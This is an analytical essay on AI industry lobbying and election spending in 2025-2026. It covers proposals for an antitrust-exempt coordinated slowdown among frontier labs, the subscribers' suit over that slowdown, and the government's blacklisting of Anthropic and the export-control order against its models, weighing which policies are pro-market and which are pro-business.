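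The biggest companies' lobbying totals overstate their lobbying on AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and trade among the other issues they lobby on. A narrower measure is lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related work, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts at almost $130 million in 2025.

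Election spending is larger, and much of it goes through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats by the November 2026 elections.

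Two opposing networks account for this money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to the network's associated nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections.

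The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. (Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

### A divided industry

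This split makes it hard to speak of a single incumbent interest. Two of the leading labs, or the people who run them, are paying to promote opposite policies. Even one company can be on both sides. OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law while its president funded a network that wants to override state laws. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so its founders have an interest in light rules for entrants as well as incumbents.

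The two sides' efforts may partly cancel out, as Zingales said the lobbying of banks and insurers once did, but only on the questions that divide the labs. The labs could still agree on matters where no rival network opposes them, such as public subsidies, and election spending would not reveal that agreement.

Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him, so the split also weakens the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

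Large sums do not prove influence either. Companies lobby more when they expect new rules, so spending may rise because an industry is losing influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. In a competitive Senate race in South Carolina, two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

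Defeats do not prove a lack of influence either. Sledge traces the strategy to a cryptocurrency super PAC, Fairshake, which used a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward its allies. A legislator who saw millions of dollars spent against Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and election results would not show it. To test this, researchers would need to compare legislators' behaviour before and after the threat, ideally alongside that of similar legislators who did not face it.

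### Public support, acquisitions and investments

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology for foreign buyers, from chips and data centres to models and applications, and the government selects which packages to support, for example with export finance. In ProMarket, Sofi warns that the program may hurt smaller firms.

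The program's demand for a complete package could favour the large labs, because a start-up usually makes only one part and so needs a place in another firm's group. A large lab in that group has little reason to admit a rival model, and a start-up left outside must compete against products with government backing. A start-up that got a place, however, might reach customers it could not reach alone. The program would be more pro-market if firms could apply with a single product and the government supported every product that met published criteria. Zingales's 2012 proposal to end government subsidies would go further and remove the support.

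In ProMarket, Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, suggest a different market-opening policy, a presumption against acquisitions by dominant AI firms. Normally the government must show that a merger is likely to harm competition, but under a presumption the buyer would have to show that it is not. This matters most when the target is young, because the harm is the loss of a possible future rival, which is hard to prove from the target's current sales. The drawback is that investors often back a start-up hoping to sell it to a large company. If that became harder, fewer start-ups might get funding, although they could still sell to buyers that are not dominant.

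Ghosal thinks Big Tech's investments in AI start-ups are no cause for alarm about competition. Unlike an acquired start-up, one that takes an investment can remain a separate competitor, so one could accept Ghosal's view and still support the presumption. Rajan and Zingales's emphasis on finance also gives Ghosal some support, since entrants need capital. Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and supplied computing capacity, which helped the young company compete with OpenAI and Google.

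A large technology company that invests in an AI start-up may gain a say in how the start-up competes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that Amazon's deal with Anthropic and Microsoft's with Mistral both fell outside UK merger review. The UK regulator can examine a deal's effect on competition only if the deal meets conditions on matters such as turnover. In Amazon's case, the regulator said it "did not need to reach a conclusion" on whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic, so its decision left open whether the investment had harmed competition.

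## Two hard cases from 2026: a joint slowdown and the blacklisting of Anthropic

In September 2026 the large labs sought Washington's help with an agreement to improve their products more slowly, which antitrust law normally forbids among competitors. Six months earlier, Zingales had defended one of those labs, Anthropic, against the Pentagon. Neither case is easy to classify as pro-market or pro-business. A slowdown deliberately restrains competition for the sake of safety, and Zingales defended a powerful company on a principle that would protect any other firm too.

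### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Pressure for a slowdown had grown over the summer. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further and proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The agreement on limits raises the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He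 asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also asked Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break antitrust law, which is a milder request than asking for an exemption (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*). *Pacing the frontier* (Reece 2026) quotes a public reply in which Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, according to Constantin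 (2026, *Sam Altman*).

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much larger request, for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for talks might let rivals compare test results, while a broad exemption might let them agree on when to release their next models.

### Why a lab would not slow down alone

The best argument for coordination is that no lab can afford to slow down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its comparison from game theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs each choose whether to race or to slow down. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, after subtracting its share of the damage from accidents:

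| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Lab races | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Each lab is $1 billion better off racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get $2 billion each. With a binding agreement to slow down, each would get $3 billion.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) gives an example of what happens without an agreement. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI training. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks no lab could be confident that the others would follow.

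Anthropic did later slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days (*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, 2026). So a lab can manage at least a short delay alone, but it may achieve very little while its rivals carry on.

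An agreement among American labs would have the same weakness if Chinese labs stayed outside it. Axios reports that US labs and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. If Goldstein and Salib are right that followers trail the leaders by about six months, an American pause longer than that could let them catch up. An antitrust exemption would remove a legal obstacle to the agreement in the US, but it wouldn't solve that problem.

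### Moat or cartel?

A slowdown protects incumbents from competition only if it burdens entrants more, so the Trump administration's description of the request as "moat-digging" fits only some kinds of slowdown. If the leaders slow down and nobody else has to, entrants can catch up. The agreement would protect the leaders from competition if they used common standards to shut out a rival's model, or persuaded Congress to impose the same limits on everyone at a cost small firms could not bear.

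Amodei did ask for legislation in November. His outline includes testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving their successors, and rules on the pace of frontier development. Whether such a law would keep rivals out depends on which firms it covers and what compliance costs them, as in the worked example of a fixed-cost rule.

A more direct worry is that a slowdown would work as a cartel, an agreement among competitors to limit competition among themselves. The table above would look the same for two firms deciding whether to keep their prices high, because each would gain from a joint agreement but be tempted to break it. Firms in a price cartel gain by taking more money from customers, while labs in a successful safety agreement gain by avoiding accidents. But one agreement could bring both kinds of gain, since labs that slow down together can also sell their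 existing models for longer before a rival makes them obsolete.

Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the labs may be sincere but thinks pacing would also help them strategically, by giving them time to reduce "overhangs", the gaps that open when models advance faster than the business around them. Amodei wrote that coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". To a safety researcher this makes the plan practical, but an antitrust lawyer would notice that companies are most likely to accept a restraint that does them no commercial harm.

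Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the companies' sincerity because they want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. The two requests can be consistent, since legislation takes time and an exemption might cover the period before a law passes. But if Congress can agree on a safety law, it is unclear why it should first let the labs write their own limits.

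Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They object to the legal shield but not to safety talks, and they set out how to structure such talks until Washington has better leadership. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, gives their objection some support from a lawyer's point of view. He argues that several existing routes give labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

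### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, less than a week after Altman's reply to Amodei, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Scripps News, the subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which could harm paying customers. They rely on public statements by the companies' leaders.

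Two chief executives' public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of a cartel by itself. Antitrust law punishes agreements, and they may each favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. It also helps the plaintiffs that Chris Lehane of OpenAI said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That shows contact between competitors, though work on safety need not include any deal about pace.

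The labs can also cite the lawsuit as an argument for legal protection. Felstead had warned in June that even when a court might eventually uphold an agreement, a lab's lawyers would fear years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and further suits from customers and states. A lab might then avoid useful cooperation as well as collusion.

### What separates a safety agreement from a cartel

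Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever their justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output.

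The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among the labs carries the most legal risk. In a middle version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Felstead notes that the commitments and checks that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

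Good intentions may not protect a joint slowdown from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, reasoning that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good and that exceptions are up to Congress. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall on people outside the market, but he would not count on it.

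In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow down AI for safety. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. This could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh competition against safety at all, arguing that they lack both the authority and the expertise, and that advocates of other social goals would soon demand the same treatment.

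Madhavi Singh's article in ProMarket addresses a similar problem outside AI: "prosocial cartels" that pursue social and commercial aims together, such as advertisers' boycotts and coalitions of companies that moderate online content. Singh opposes giving them free-speech immunity under the First Amendment and wants courts to use the rule of reason. If courts took that approach to AI safety, they would consider the arguments for a joint slowdown but would not automatically protect it. The engineers' case suggests that the labs would still have to show some benefit to competition, and preventing a disaster might not count as one.

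Mark MacCarthy is more open to an exemption for social media. ProMarket's *How Can the FTC Protect Free Speech?* summarises his view that joint decisions on content moderation would be illegal under existing case law but might do some good if they were transparent. He suggests that Congress consider an exemption like the one it once gave broadcast networks. An earlier Lawfare article proposed a similar exemption for AI safety, modelled on the existing one for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

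Sharing information about a threat restrains competition much less than agreeing on a pace. Suppose several labs agree to run the same test for help with biological weapons, and each holds back any model that fails until it has fixed the problem. They can still compete to pass the test sooner and to offer better models afterwards. Now suppose they agree instead that none will release a new model before June. A harmless model would have to wait as long as a dangerous one, and no lab would gain by making its model safer. The test agreement is more plausibly about safety, although a demanding test could still exclude a small rival if the leaders controlled it.

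### Letting the states supervise

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can already authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The ProMarket article *States Can Facilitate an AI Slowdown Without the Federal Government* also proposes acting through the states. That route would avoid the need to persuade Congress or an administration that has dismissed the labs' request.

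Federal antitrust law can permit such a step through the state-action doctrine, which dates from the Supreme Court's decision in Parker v. Brown (1943). Private companies can rely on the doctrine if the state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what the companies do. A state that allowed labs to cooperate would therefore also have to supervise their cooperation.

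The doctrine's history is a reason for caution. Parker upheld a clearly pro-business policy, a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up. In 2015 the Court refused the same protection to North Carolina's dental board, which was made up mostly of practising dentists and had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the state. An AI slowdown under a board that depended on the labs for its experts could likewise end up protecting the labs from cheaper rivals. One state would also be deciding for customers everywhere, and California, an obvious candidate, has a large economic interest in the labs.

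Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that supervision is also the weak point in Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can punish the bank. He argues that an evaluator without that backing, earning a fraction of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but he also thinks each of the proposals benefits Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public.

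### Zingales defends a large lab

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over limits the company wanted on the government's use of its model, Claude. According to Zingales's account in ProMarket on March 4, 2026, Anthropic had supplied Claude for military use under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon accepted those terms but later demanded that Anthropic drop them. When Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label previously reserved for firms from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Zingales says the designation bars every military contractor from using Anthropic's products.

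The military is the only buyer of national defence in the United States, which makes it a monopsonist, the buyer's equivalent of a monopolist. Zingales's economic argument is that it may choose its suppliers but may not use its size to ruin one that disobeys. He calls the blacklisting an antitrust violation by the state and expects it to do lasting damage, because entrepreneurs will not invest in supplying a government that behaves this way. He uses the distinction by name, saying that the administration's policy "is not pro-market; it is destroying free markets".

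Zingales's defence of Anthropic is pro-market, even though it protects the profits of a leading incumbent, provided he would apply the same rule to a firm he disliked. The rule is that the government may refuse to buy from a company but may not punish it for its terms. This protects every supplier, and an entrant may need it most because it is less able to survive a boycott. Blacklisting Anthropic also leaves the other labs with one fewer competitor for military work.

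Some of the supporting arguments are weaker. Zingales says that Anthropic's executives would have broken their duty to shareholders by dropping the restrictions, but directors normally have wide freedom to change a contract, and many investors would have welcomed the revenue. He compares Anthropic with Hobby Lobby, the retailer whose owners won a religious exemption from a rule on insurance cover for contraception. But Hobby Lobby was resisting a law that applied to it as an employer, while Anthropic was negotiating a sale. He also says that the government could have used the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions, and he takes its choice of a blacklist instead as proof that it wanted to punish the company. The Act does offer a legal procedure with a stated purpose, but compulsion would limit the company's freedom more directly than a lost contract.

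The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use a model for any lawful purpose, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations go ahead. This is a serious point, because officers who have built a system around Claude cannot easily replace it in a crisis, and elected governments are supposed to control the military. Zingales has warned about private concentrations of power, and a lab that could veto military decisions would be one. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by ending the contract and buying elsewhere. It needed a further reason to stop other companies from using Claude in work unrelated to defence.

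Anthropic sued, and the preliminary rulings differed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it heard the case.

### The export-control order

Three months after Zingales wrote, the government used a different power against Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6.

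An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. A lab that knows the government can force a model off the market has good reason to seek approval before release, even if the framework is called voluntary.

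Amodei's proposal of the same month would let the government block only models that failed independent tests. A lab can learn from a published test what its model must do. Unwritten approval favours companies that know the right officials, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. That secrecy would be harder for an entrant to deal with than for a large lab. But the first company to lose its models was a leading incumbent, so the episode fits Zingales's fear of arbitrary power better than it fits a theory in which the large labs control their regulator.

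### The price of safety and the power to decide

Much of the disagreement over the slowdown is about how much competition a given safety gain is worth. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers use the time well. Somebody who shares that estimate will accept slower product improvements and less competition in return. For the subscribers who sued, the slowdown means that a service they pay for improves more slowly. In a comment to a federal inquiry on collaboration between competitors, the Mercatus Center would ask whether an agreement is likely to hurt consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. A slowdown suppresses some innovation by design, so its supporters need evidence that the accidents it prevents would hurt consumers more than the lost innovation does.

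People who accept that tradeoff can still disagree about who should decide its terms. A broad antitrust exemption would leave much of that decision to the labs, which know the technology best but have a financial stake in the outcome. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. He considers such a law unlikely in the near term. Guidance from the FTC and the Justice Department would be quicker, but both belong to the same executive branch that blacklisted Anthropic and forced it to withdraw two models. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would meet part of Zingales's objection to arbitrary power. The government would also have to write the tests itself to meet Karpf's objection.
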